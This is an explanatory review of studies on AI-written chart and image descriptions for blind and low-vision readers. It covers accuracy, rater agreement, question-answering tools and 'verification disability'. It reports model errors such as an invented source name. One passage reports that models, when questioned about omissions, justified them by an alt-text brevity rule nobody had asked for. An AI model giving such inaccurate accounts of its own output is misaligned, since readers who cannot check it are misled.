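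Eleven legally blind people who use screen readers every day then read the COVID-19 description, after about nine minutes of training. They found it informative and generally thought it was the right length. All valued its headings. Several slowed down their screen readers for passages with many numbers. One said that a sighted reader can skim "281", while a listener has to hear "two hundred and eighty-one". This supports the Swiss readers' request for rounded figures beside a table.

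Participants who liked the text didn't always understand it. Four of the 11 couldn't correctly name the most common combination, although it appears near the beginning of the description. Two participants with some remaining sight later looked at the plot under magnification and found that it didn't match what they had imagined, because they had pictured the bars but not the grid of dots. The team then added bullet points and a glossary, but didn't test the new version with readers.

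### A blind expert compares rules with models

In late summer 2024, McNutt and colleagues also had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o describe UpSet plots. In one set of runs, Claude described a plot of film genres while the team removed parts of its prompt, such as the data or the sample description. In the other, both models had the full prompt and described three datasets: film genres, countries' membership of international organisations, and the film data again with the genres replaced by names such as "set_1". Researchers counted the facts in each text and sorted them by level, and the blind co-author read and rated the models' texts.

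| Descriptions | Average length |
|---|---|
| Rule-based | 290 words |
| Claude, with parts of the prompt removed | 325 words |
| Claude and GPT-4o, with the full prompt | 384 words |

The rule-based texts were the shortest but contained substantially more facts on average. More facts may not make a text better to listen to, since the Swiss readers complained about texts full of numbers. The co-author liked some of the models' language, such as the phrase "long tail distribution", and said he would expect to find one text on a news website.

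The models' texts contained more mistakes than the rule-based ones, and some contained many false statements. GPT-4o repeated itself and made false statements more often than Claude. The researchers describe their error counts as lower bounds because they may have missed subtler mistakes. The co-author worried that a model had "cherry picked" interesting details or misread the data, but he couldn't check this by looking at the plot.

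When Claude didn't receive the data, it produced far fewer facts, and the co-author said he couldn't build a mental picture of the chart. With "set_1" in place of "Drama", he found both models' texts hard to follow. Counting facts by level would not have revealed this problem, because the mix of levels was much the same as before.

Most surprisingly, the co-author specifically liked the Level 4 content because it gave concrete examples to support the claims, whereas most blind readers in the 2021 ranking study wanted interpretation left out. The rules produced no Level 4 content, by design. The models added the most when they described the international organisations, probably because their training data contained a lot about bodies like the World Health Organization.

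The two results are compatible because the ranking study presented the Level 4 text alone, while the co-author read it as part of a full description. Some of the Level 4 text the co-author read was also closely based on the chart. For example, Claude wrote that countries tend to join several international bodies instead of isolating themselves in one, which readers can partly check against the membership figures.

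This was still one person's opinion, and he may have favoured the rule-based texts because he had helped design them or was used to them. The models' output also changed between runs. Even with randomness set to zero, two of Claude's descriptions from identical inputs differed noticeably, including in how much Level 4 content they had. Both models are now more than two years old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. The observations about unfamiliar labels and missing data depend less on the model's age.

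### Sighted people who read only the text

Researchers can use sighted people as stand-ins for blind readers by hiding the chart from them. McNutt and colleagues asked 83 sighted people questions about three UpSet plots. Each person used only the plot for one dataset, only the rule-based text for another and both for a third.

| Dataset | Plot only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 symptoms | 95.1% correct | 86.1% | 95.7% |
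| International organisations | 87.1% | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Tennis champions | 79.2% | 87.5% | 81.7% |

Across the datasets, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the text alone and the plot. People using the text took about 2 minutes 45 seconds per dataset, 42 seconds longer than with the plot. The time difference would probably be larger for blind readers, who can't scan the page.

This kind of test shows whether the text contains the answers and whether a reader can find them, but not how the text works through a screen reader. The text-only score was lowest for the COVID-19 dataset, which also confused some of the blind participants, so sighted readers may at least help identify descriptions that are hard for everyone.

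### Sighted people who assess instead of write

Sighted people can also judge descriptions while looking at the image. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sightation Counts* that this is a better use of sighted people's time than writing descriptions. Descriptions by sighted writers are expensive and tend to reflect what sighted people find useful. Checking a model's text is easier, so a project can recruit more people and depend less on the habits of a few writers.

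The study used school science diagrams, such as food webs and drawings of the Earth's orbit, not data charts. GPT-4o mini and a large open model, Qwen2-VL-72B, each wrote two descriptions of every diagram: a plain one from the image alone, and a guided one from the image and a set of question-and-answer pairs about it. A model had written these pairs beforehand to draw attention to the important parts of the diagram.

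Thirty sighted people assessed nearly 4,000 descriptions of 998 diagrams. They chose the better of each pair, rated every description and picked its best sentence. The ratings covered factuality, informativeness, succinctness and "diversity", which meant describing the diagram from several perspectives. The team used these judgements to train two smaller versions of Qwen2-VL, with two and seven billion parameters (2B and 7B).

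Seventeen teachers from schools for visually impaired pupils then rated the results. Nine were sighted, and eight were blind or had low vision, all in the most severe category of impairment. The blind and low-vision teachers rated how useful each text would be as a summary, for answering multiple-choice questions, and for answering open-ended questions. The sighted teachers, who could see the diagrams, estimated how useful each text would be to a blind or low-vision reader.

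Kang and colleagues report the gains as effect sizes, using Cohen's d:

d = (average rating of the second set − average rating of the first set) ÷ pooled standard deviation

Guidance raised the trained 2B model's three usefulness ratings by d = 0.57, 0.92 and 0.77, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small and 0.8 as large. It slightly lowered all three ratings for the untrained version, so guidance seemed to help the small model only after training.

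The evidence that training itself helped is weaker. According to the paper's introduction, training raised the 2B model's usefulness ratings by an average of 1.67 standard deviations. But the gains in the results for plain descriptions are 0.20, 0.29 and 1.01, which average 0.50. Different teachers also rated the trained and untrained versions, so a difference between raters could look like an effect of training. In the unadjusted ratings, plain descriptions from the 2B model scored lower for usefulness after training, although according to the paper those figures should not be compared directly.

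### How often sighted and blind teachers agreed

The comparisons within each pair of descriptions are more reliable, and they directly test how well sighted teachers can stand in for blind and low-vision (BLV) readers. The table shows the sighted teachers' estimate of usefulness to BLV readers alongside the average of the three usefulness ratings from BLV teachers.

| First description → second description | Sighted teachers | BLV teachers | Same preference? |
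|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, plain → guided | 3.35 → 3.40 | 3.01 → 3.25 | Yes |
| Untrained 2B, plain → guided | 3.93 → 3.98 | 3.28 → 3.24 | No |
| Trained 2B, plain → guided | 4.34 → 4.50 | 2.68 → 3.39 | Yes |
| Untrained 7B, plain → guided | 4.37 → 3.97 | 4.12 → 4.18 | No |
| Trained 7B, plain → guided | 4.03 → 3.95 | 4.03 → 3.96 | Yes |
| Untrained 72B, plain → trained 7B, guided | 3.35 → 2.98 | 3.78 → 4.43 | No |
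| Untrained 7B, plain → trained 2B, guided | 4.65 → 4.28 | 4.20 → 4.35 | No |

The groups preferred the same description in only three of the seven comparisons, about what chance would produce. Several differences are too small to mean much, but the groups clearly disagreed in the sixth comparison. A developer who relied on the sighted teachers would have kept the large untrained model, while the BLV teachers found the small trained one considerably more useful.

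The model QVQ-72B-Preview, used as a judge, rated the same pairs on the four qualities that the 30 sighted assessors had used. Its average ratings favoured the same description as the sighted teachers' in six of the seven comparisons, and the same one as the blind and low-vision (BLV) teachers' in two. Kang and colleagues conclude that the judge failed to capture BLV readers' perspectives.

The sighted teachers may have been right. In the sixth comparison, they rated the small model's texts less informative than the large model's (2.95 against 3.33) and about equally factual. The BLV teachers rated the small model's texts much more succinct (4.55 against 3.60). But the BLV teachers couldn't see what the shorter texts omitted, and they had to estimate how well each text would help someone answer questions about the diagram. Having them answer real questions would have shown whether the omissions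 mattered.

Blind and sighted raters broadly agreed in Kreiss and colleagues' study of photographs, but the descriptions they rated varied widely in length and probably included some obviously bad ones. Two fluent descriptions from similar models are harder to rank, so the preferences of each group matter more. Sighted raters can probably stand in for blind readers to reject poor descriptions, but not reliably to choose between good ones.

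### University staff who write with and without AI

Universities employ disability-services staff to write alt text for course materials, often on subjects they have never studied. In *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures*, Raees, Iwamoto and colleagues (2026) recruited 12 of these staff to describe figures from four papers on human-computer interaction (HCI), including bar charts, classroom plans and system diagrams. Each participant wrote alt text for up to four figures on their own, then for four from another paper with ChatGPT-4o's help.

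With ChatGPT, everyone finished within 20 minutes, whereas without it everyone used the full 50 minutes and two people did not finish. The texts written with ChatGPT averaged 141 words, compared with 104 for those written without it.

The researchers dropped four figures with incomplete texts and scored the remaining 72 texts against a checklist. They then kept one unaided and one AI-assisted text for each of the 12 figures left. Eleven HCI experts rated these texts on five-point scales without knowing how each had been written. Each expert saw half of the figures.

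| Quality | Staff alone | Staff with ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.73 | 4.27 |
| Completeness | 3.80 | 4.41 |
| Clarity | 3.60 | 4.24 |
| Effectiveness | 3.17 | 4.15 |
| Descriptiveness | 3.16 | 4.15 |

One figure was a bar chart of how well people could guess distorted words, with or without knowing the original. The unaided text explained the finding but gave no values. The AI-assisted text named both axes and all eight kinds of distortion, and gave values such as about 90% with prior knowledge compared with 70% without. Many blind readers in earlier interviews asked for this kind of detail, so they might well have agreed with the experts about this chart.

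The advantage was largest for complex figures. For figures of medium complexity, the experts found no clear difference, though they rated the unaided texts slightly higher for accuracy (4.43 versus 4.27).

About 65% of staff requests simply told ChatGPT to write the text, and fewer than 10% asked for improvements. One AI-assisted description placed a set of lamps in the centre of each group of desks, but an expert noticed that some were at the far end. A blind student would have had no reason to doubt the description. One participant worried that a student could rely on a mistaken description and give the wrong answer in an exam.

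The writers' confidence didn't reliably predict how experts rated their texts, so it couldn't replace checking. For texts they wrote alone, greater confidence went with slightly lower ratings (a correlation of −0.33), while for AI-assisted texts the correlation was only 0.11. The experts couldn't reliably recognise AI involvement. They attributed 42% of the unaided texts to AI alone and 45% of the AI-assisted texts to a human alone.

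The experiment suggests that ChatGPT-4o helped staff who didn't know the subject write faster and probably better, though how much better is less certain. Everyone wrote without AI first, so some of the improvement could come from practice. The researchers chose which texts the experts rated, so the ratings may not represent typical output. No text came from ChatGPT alone, so the experiment can't show how much the staff contributed.

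The statistical tests overstate how certain the results are. Raees and colleagues say they combined the ratings for each text before testing. But with 12 texts in each group, their test statistic could be at most 144, and they report values up to 2,977. The tests must have treated all 66 ratings in each group as independent, although they came from 11 people judging the same few texts. The researchers left evaluation by blind and low-vision readers to future work.

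### Experts who look for errors

Subject experts are most useful for finding problems that blind readers can't detect. Risi, Donati and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Accessibility*, used 533 images from 16 Italian science and mathematics textbooks. Expert annotators recorded whether each AI description had omissions, invented content, inaccuracies or the wrong image category. The score was 4 minus the number of these problems, so a minor omission lowered it as much as an invented value.

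OpenAI's o4-mini did well with simple, clearly labelled images. For one curve, it correctly gave the three horizontal-axis crossings and the lowest and highest points. It did much worse on images that required reasoning about quantities, such as unlabelled charts. Only about 7% of the images were graphs or function plots, so the result for charts is based on a small part of the collection.

The Swiss study used only this same model to judge correctness. The model also had the underlying data, which should have helped, but its difficulties with charts are a good reason to have a sighted person check at least a sample of its judgments.

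### What such small groups can show

The Swiss study's 60 sets of ratings came from five people. Collecting more ratings from the same five would give a better estimate of their opinions but wouldn't reveal much about anyone else's. Suppose all five found a description clear. Even if they were a random sample, up to 45% of visually impaired readers could still find it unclear, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 11 readers, the figure would be 24%. Researchers would need nearly 100 readers to estimate the share to within ten percentage points.

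The *Sightation* results may depend on even fewer people. The paper reports seven comparisons of paired descriptions, and its eight BLV teachers each rated 40 diagrams, so one or two teachers may have supplied all the ratings for some comparisons. Their disagreement with the sighted teachers could then partly reflect individual taste. The results are enough to show that developers shouldn't assume the two groups agree, but not to estimate how often they disagree.

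Small groups are much better at finding faults. If a problem affects 30% of readers, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five readers will run into it. The five Swiss readers noticed passages that a screen reader handled badly and sentences that assumed the reader could see the chart. Sighted raters with the chart in front of them could easily have missed both.

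## Readers who question and check the model

Researchers can use ratings to learn how listeners felt about a finished description. They can also watch people use a description to learn what those people still want to know afterward, which statements they doubt, and how they try to check them. In most of these studies, blind and low-vision (BLV) people asked a model questions about a chart while researchers recorded the exchange.

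### Putting questions to a chart

The program MAIDR presents a chart as text, braille and sound, with tones that follow the data values. In *MAIDR Meets AI*, Seo, Kamath and colleagues (2024) added a chatbot to it. According to documentation from xability, which publishes the program, MAIDR's AI descriptions come from OpenAI's GPT-4 Vision and Google's Gemini Pro Vision.

Eight blind or low-vision people thought aloud while they used the program to interpret box plots. A box plot of the museum's daily attendance would have a box around the middle half of the days, a line inside it for the median, and whiskers and dots for the quietest and busiest days. Participants could switch between sound, braille, text and the chatbot, which showed several AI answers to each question side by side.

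They preferred descriptions that combined exact statistics with a plain-language interpretation. Many also wanted the model to point out unusual features unprompted, so they didn't have to ask about every part of the chart.

Participants knew that the answers could be wrong. They compared an answer with the sound of the chart, compared the AI answers with one another, or asked the same question again in different words. If a model claimed that museum attendance rose every year, listeners could catch the mistake from the lower tone for 2023, though few would hear the difference between 48,000 and 47,000. People with stronger data skills were better at catching errors. The study had only eight participants and tested two models that were replaced long ago, so it can't show how often such errors happen now, but the same checks still work with newer models.

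MAIDR works only if someone has supplied the chart's data. *Making Charts Speak* (Das, Tarun and Mueller, 2026) presents GraphWhisper, a system for charts that exist only as JPEG or PNG images. Its prompt tells a model to identify which of twelve chart types the image shows, then extract the data by a procedure written for that type, with arithmetic checks. For example, the slices of a pie chart must add up to 360 degrees. In a stacked bar, the model subtracts the value at the bottom of each segment from the value at the top, so a segment that runs from 20 to 50 counts as 30. The reader hears an automatic summary, asks questions by voice or keyboard, and gets suggested further questions and a plain-language note on the answer's confidence level.

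With this prompting, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 answered 52 of 53 questions correctly on VLAT, a test of how well people read charts. An earlier version of the method scored 50.17, and the human baseline is 28.82. These older scores are fractional, probably because they deduct points for wrong guesses, so they aren't exactly comparable with a count of 52, but the model's lead over people is too large for that to matter. Arithmetic checks can still miss errors such as swapped labels on two pie slices, because the angles still add up to 360 degrees.

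Fifteen BLV screen reader users then tried GraphWhisper in 45-minute sessions. They asked 185 questions, and 174 answers (94%) were correct. At that error rate, a person who asks twelve questions, about the average, has a roughly even chance of hearing at least one wrong answer. Participants' average ratings for qualities such as ease of use and usefulness all fell between 4.87 and 5.0 out of 5, but these ratings don't show whether anyone noticed the errors. Everyone found the confidence notes helpful, but a better test would be whether the notes indicated low confidence in the eleven wrong answers. Accuracy also fell to 68% on compressed images below 150 dots per inch, so much of the gain could be lost on small or repeatedly saved copies of a chart.

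### Learning a chart type by touch or by conversation

A reader who has never come across a violin plot may not know what to ask about one. *Touching or Chatting* (He, McCracken and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could teach people unfamiliar chart types or whether they still needed something to touch.

Twelve legally blind people, all braille readers, each learned two chart types, the violin plot and the clustered heatmap. A violin plot shows each group as an outline, which is widest where most of the values lie. A clustered heatmap places similar rows and columns together, and branching lines called a dendrogram show which ones are most alike. Each participant learned one type from a 3D-printed model, written instructions and a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They learned the other from text and the chatbot alone. The researchers varied the order and which chart type came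 with the 3D-printed model.

After about 18 minutes of learning, participants answered five questions about the chart type. They practised on a simple dataset, then explored a harder one with a short alt text and the chatbot, but no printed model of it. They then answered five questions about the harder dataset from memory. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of answers.

| Subject of the questions | With printed model, text and chatbot | With text and chatbot |
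|---|---|---|
| The chart type | 18 correct, 22 partly correct, 20 wrong | 19 correct, 27 partly correct, 14 wrong |
| The new dataset as a whole | 15 correct, 6 partly correct, 3 wrong | 15 correct, 6 partly correct, 3 wrong |
| Figures, trends and surprises in the new dataset | 18 good, 10 OK, 8 bad | 16 good, 9 OK, 11 bad |

The printed models didn't improve people's understanding of the chart types, and the small gain in the last row could easily be due to chance. Yet 11 of the 12 participants preferred learning with the model, and the twelfth said it depended on how complex the chart was. For learning a chart type, they rated the printed models 4.83 out of 5 and the chatbot 4.00. They rated the chatbot 4.75 for exploring new data.

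He and colleagues suggest that the sample was too small, the lesson too short or the questions poorly suited to what people had learned. Any of these could be true, but for now the study is evidence of what BLV readers prefer, not of what teaches them best.

The interviews partly explain the preference. One participant who had learned the violin plot without a tactile model wanted to know how many times the outline widened for Asia or Africa, but he couldn't find out from the alt text or the chatbot. Another had felt the two bulges in a printed violin plot of penguin weights and learned that they could mean two subgroups. He said he could now ask which subgroups produced the peaks in a new chart.

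Dendrograms were hard to understand even with a printed model. One man asked why Dwayne Johnson's line joined almost everyone else's in a heatmap of actors and film genres. The chatbot gave him a lot of technical detail about clustering, but he remained confused. He understood immediately when an interviewer explained that the most similar actors pair up first, the pairs merge, and Johnson joins last because he is least like the others. The interviewer had recognised what he was missing, whereas the chatbot had answered the question as he worded it.

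Four participants asked the chatbot nothing while learning either chart type, and five asked about only one of the two. Most of these nine said the instructions were clear enough, but their later answers weren't always right. One woman found the violin plot hard but didn't ask for help "because I don't know what to ask it". Readers need some idea of a chart before they can ask about it, so a chatbot is a poor substitute for a good opening description.

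### What a fixed caption leaves unanswered

While exploring the harder datasets, He's participants made 138 substantive requests. Of these, 99 were answerable from the chart and its data, but 30 of those 99 needed details that the chart didn't show. For example, the violin plot grouped countries by continent, and people asked which individual countries had the highest and lowest scores on the Human Development Index, a measure of development from 0 to 1. A sighted reader couldn't have found those countries by looking at the chart, so even a perfect description of it would have left them out.

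Other requests combined parts of the data in ways that no writer would predict. One was to contrast the lower half of Europe with the upper half of Africa. The heatmap covered 15 countries and nine topics, so it had 135 cells and more than 9,000 pairs of cells to compare. Even a well-written caption has to leave out nearly all of these comparisons.

Participants also asked for explanations, such as why northern European countries score so highly. That is Level 4 content, which most blind readers in the 2021 ranking study wanted left out of descriptions. In GraphWhisper's trial, 33 of the 185 questions were "contextual", meaning they generally needed information from outside the chart. Readers who don't want explanations included in a description may still want one when they ask for it.

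These counts don't measure how many questions a good long description would leave open, because the researchers deliberately cut the alt text to a summary, urged people to question the chatbot, and showed them sample questions at Levels 2 to 4 beforehand.

Readers ask other kinds of questions about maps. *GeoVisA11y* reports that two blind people who helped design its map system asked for the shape of Alabama, the neighbours of Tennessee, and the population density "here", meaning the state they had just moved to. The system uses GPT-4o mini to replace "here" with the state's name before it looks up the answer. Fixed alt text can't answer a question about "here" because it doesn't track the reader's position on the map.

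*VizAbility* (2023), an earlier system, uses a different method for each kind of question. It sends questions about values to a program that reads the data table and questions about context to a web search. For questions about getting around the chart, it calculates the shortest route from the reader's position to the part they want. Its developers tested it on 979 questions BLV people had asked in earlier research, plus 48 artificial ones.

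### Text that readers can navigate

Readers who don't know what to ask can explore an outline instead. MIT CSAIL's *Olli* presents an open-source tool that turns an existing chart into text at several levels of detail, which readers move through with the keyboard. For the museum chart, the top line might read "Attendance rose from 2020 to 2024, apart from a dip in 2023." A listener who wants only the overview can stop there. The next level down would list the axes. The vertical axis would be split into ranges of values, and the range from 40,000 to 50,000 would contain 2020 and 2023 with their exact figures.

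Software usually divides an axis into equal steps, which mean little to readers new to the subject, who may not know whether ten miles per gallon is a large difference between two cars. In *Semantic Scaffolding*, Zong and Pedraza Pineros (2025) used GPT-4o mini to create more meaningful groups for Olli. Some groups divide one column of data into named ranges, such as low and high crop yields. Others select records by their values in several columns. Each group has a name, an explanation and a rule. For example, "Fuel Efficient Japanese Cars" has a sentence about Japanese engineering and the rule that the car is from Japan and gets at least 25 miles per gallon.

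The rule shows readers exactly which cars the name covers, and software can apply it to the data, but readers can't use it to confirm the sentence about engineering. During development, GPT-4o mini also produced a group about the effect of COVID-19 on employment, although the data ended in 2010. When columns were labeled only "category" and "value", the model treated the data as describing consumer products. Some rules didn't match their explanations.

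Fifteen BLV screen reader users explored the outlines in 100-minute interviews. Several first guessed that a table of flipper lengths and body masses described fish, seals or dolphins, then learned from the named groups that the animals were penguins. One participant, who had used question-answering tools, said it was unfair to expect people to ask the right questions about data they knew nothing about.

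Participants also questioned the groups. One wondered where the cutoff for a "gas guzzler" came from and whether it was arbitrary. Another knew that car makers classify vehicles differently and suggested adding a category. Several wanted sighted colleagues to have the same groups, because an explanation that only the blind person hears makes it harder to discuss the chart together.

The interviews show how people reacted to the outlines, but the study didn't compare outlines with ordinary alt text or count how many bad groups people caught. Outlines also may not suit everyone. *Q&A or Document-Based?* (2026) compared structured documents with a question-answering system among 16 screen reader users. Some liked the documents' explicit structure, and the question-answering system's conversational style also appealed to users. The comparison used collections of documents rather than charts,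 but a publisher could reasonably offer both outlines and question answering.

### Verification disability and compelled reliance

A reader can question a description only if there is something to check it against. In *Playing telephone with generative models*, Elavsky and Bearfield (2025) use the term "verification disability" for situations in which people have no adequate way to check a model's output. They draw on the social model of disability, which attributes disability to barriers around a person rather than to the person's body. On this view, a chart description that readers cannot check removes an old barrier but creates a new one. Sighted people also face the new barrier when one automated system passes its results to another and nobody sees the original.

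The result is "compelled reliance," in which the reader has no reasonable alternative to trusting the model. The problem is worst when the model is mostly right. Suppose 94 of its 100 answers are correct. A reader who rejects them all avoids six errors but loses 94 correct answers, so it makes sense to trust the model, even though that means believing the six errors too. Elavsky and Bearfield add that responsibility becomes hard to assign. If a person writes a harmful description, readers can hold that person or their employer to account, but a model's description may involve a model developer, an app maker and a publisher.

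To illustrate the danger, they played a version of telephone, the game in which a message changes as players whisper it to one another. They started with Elavsky's 2017 bar chart of money lost to theft in the United States. A model described the chart, then drew a new one from the description alone. They repeated this cycle, starting a new chat for each step. One chain used only GPT-4o, and another used only Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the values in billions of dollars after two redrawings.

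| Type of theft | Original chart | GPT-4o's chain | Claude's chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| Car theft | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4 |
| Burglary | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Larceny | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Wage theft | more than 19 | 19.1 | 19 |

Both chains lost the words "more than", so a minimum estimate of wage theft became an exact amount. Claude's redrawn bars had no printed values, which probably explains why its later figures drifted. The original bars hung downwards to suggest loss, but both models' first descriptions and redrawn charts left this out.

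The models also invented a source. The original chart's source line misprinted "EPI", for the Economic Policy Institute, as "EPF". When Elavsky and Bearfield finally asked for a description for a blind reader, both models credited an "Economic Policy Foundation". Those descriptions also left out important information. When the models were questioned, their answer was that alt text should be short, though nobody had asked for alt text.

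Elavsky had drawn the chart to start a discussion about the lack of data on wage theft. The models generated different purposes for it, and a blind reader would have had no reason to doubt them.

Elavsky and Bearfield explicitly offer all this as a provocation to other researchers, not as a measurement. They used one unusual chart and two models that newer ones have replaced. They write that both models immediately corrected the typo without saying so, but the transcript of GPT-4o's first description still has "EPF".

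The chain also exaggerates what most readers would experience, because a blind reader normally hears the first description. In both transcripts, that description gave all five amounts correctly, including "more than" or "over" 19 billion. Most of the errors in the numbers came from redrawing the chart. The chain is more useful as a warning about charts that models draw from other models' text. Such charts will become more common as people use AI to make charts as well as describe them.

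Watching readers provides better evidence of compelled reliance. In *GeoVisA11y*, six screen reader users and six sighted people explored maps with the same question-answering system. The screen reader users tended to trust its descriptions more, while the size of regions on the map seemed to sway the sighted users. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) cites earlier research in which blind and low-vision people caught only about half the errors made by object recognition software. Objects are usually easier to check than charts, because a person can pick them up.

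### An imperfect description or none

Elavsky and Bearfield suggest that authors should sometimes do without models and learn to describe their charts themselves. But many authors currently write no descriptions, so a blind reader's choice is often between a model's description and none. A participant in He's study expected 3D printing charts on demand to remain impractical for some time, and said many blind people would be "quite happy" with text and a chatbot if the chatbot could be as accurate as the one in the study.

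This reply is convincing for everyday reading, but readers who get no figure at least know that something is missing, while readers who get a false one may not realize it. If someone reading about the museum out of curiosity hears 58,000 instead of 48,000 for 2023, little harm follows. For a doctor comparing death rates, one of Elavsky and Bearfield's examples, a wrong number could be worse than none. Participants in the *Semantic Scaffolding* study similarly said they would check more carefully for work or a presentation.

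The reply also applies better to readers than to publishers. A reader who runs another person's chart through an app may have no better option, but a newspaper with the data on file can have one employee check the text once for everyone who will hear it.

### Tables, links to evidence and second opinions

Blind people already check AI descriptions in many ways. The 26 frequent users interviewed for *Misfitting With AI* (2024) tried the tools first in familiar, low-risk situations, used their other senses, switched between apps and asked sighted people. They disagreed about whether confidence ratings would help. One of He's participants asked the chatbot about Kansas, which wasn't in the data, to see whether it would go beyond what it was given.

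A data table is the most direct check on a figure. Elavsky and Bearfield recommend it as one alternative, along with turning the data into sound, asking a friend and looking for the author's own description. A listener needs only two rows to check a dip in 2023. In the *Semantic Scaffolding* interviews, one participant checked a group's rule against the table. But if the only available table was extracted from the image by a model, the table and the description may contain the same mistake.

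Links from claims to evidence could make checking faster. Each rule in *Semantic Scaffolding*, for example, links a named group to the records behind it. The labels in *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* are a weaker form of link because the model assigns them to its own claims. Neither study measured whether these aids helped readers catch more errors.

Chen and colleagues tested the third remedy, several descriptions of the same image. They had three models describe each image three times, then presented the nine descriptions as a plain list, as a single text that included the alternatives ("the chair is red, pink, or magenta"), or as a summary of where the descriptions agreed and disagreed. For the museum chart, such a summary might read, "All nine descriptions give 2024 as the peak. Seven put attendance in 2023 at 48,000 and two at 58,000." A listener would then know to look up the 2023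 figure.

Fifteen blind and low-vision people who regularly used AI descriptions took part. With the summary and the combined text, they identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as with a single description. Fourteen preferred seeing variations to a single description, and 11 ranked the summary as their favourite format. The summary also reduces the need to compare whole answers, which some participants in the MAIDR study found tiring.

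This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, but the experiment used images in general, not only charts. Participants also rated the models as less reliable after seeing the variations. Lower trust could help them catch false claims, but it could also make them doubt true ones.

Agreement between models doesn't prove a claim either. GPT-4o's and Claude's final descriptions of Elavsky's chart both named an invented "Economic Policy Foundation", so a summary of the two would have shown full agreement on it. A reader would have needed the author's source note to find the mistake.
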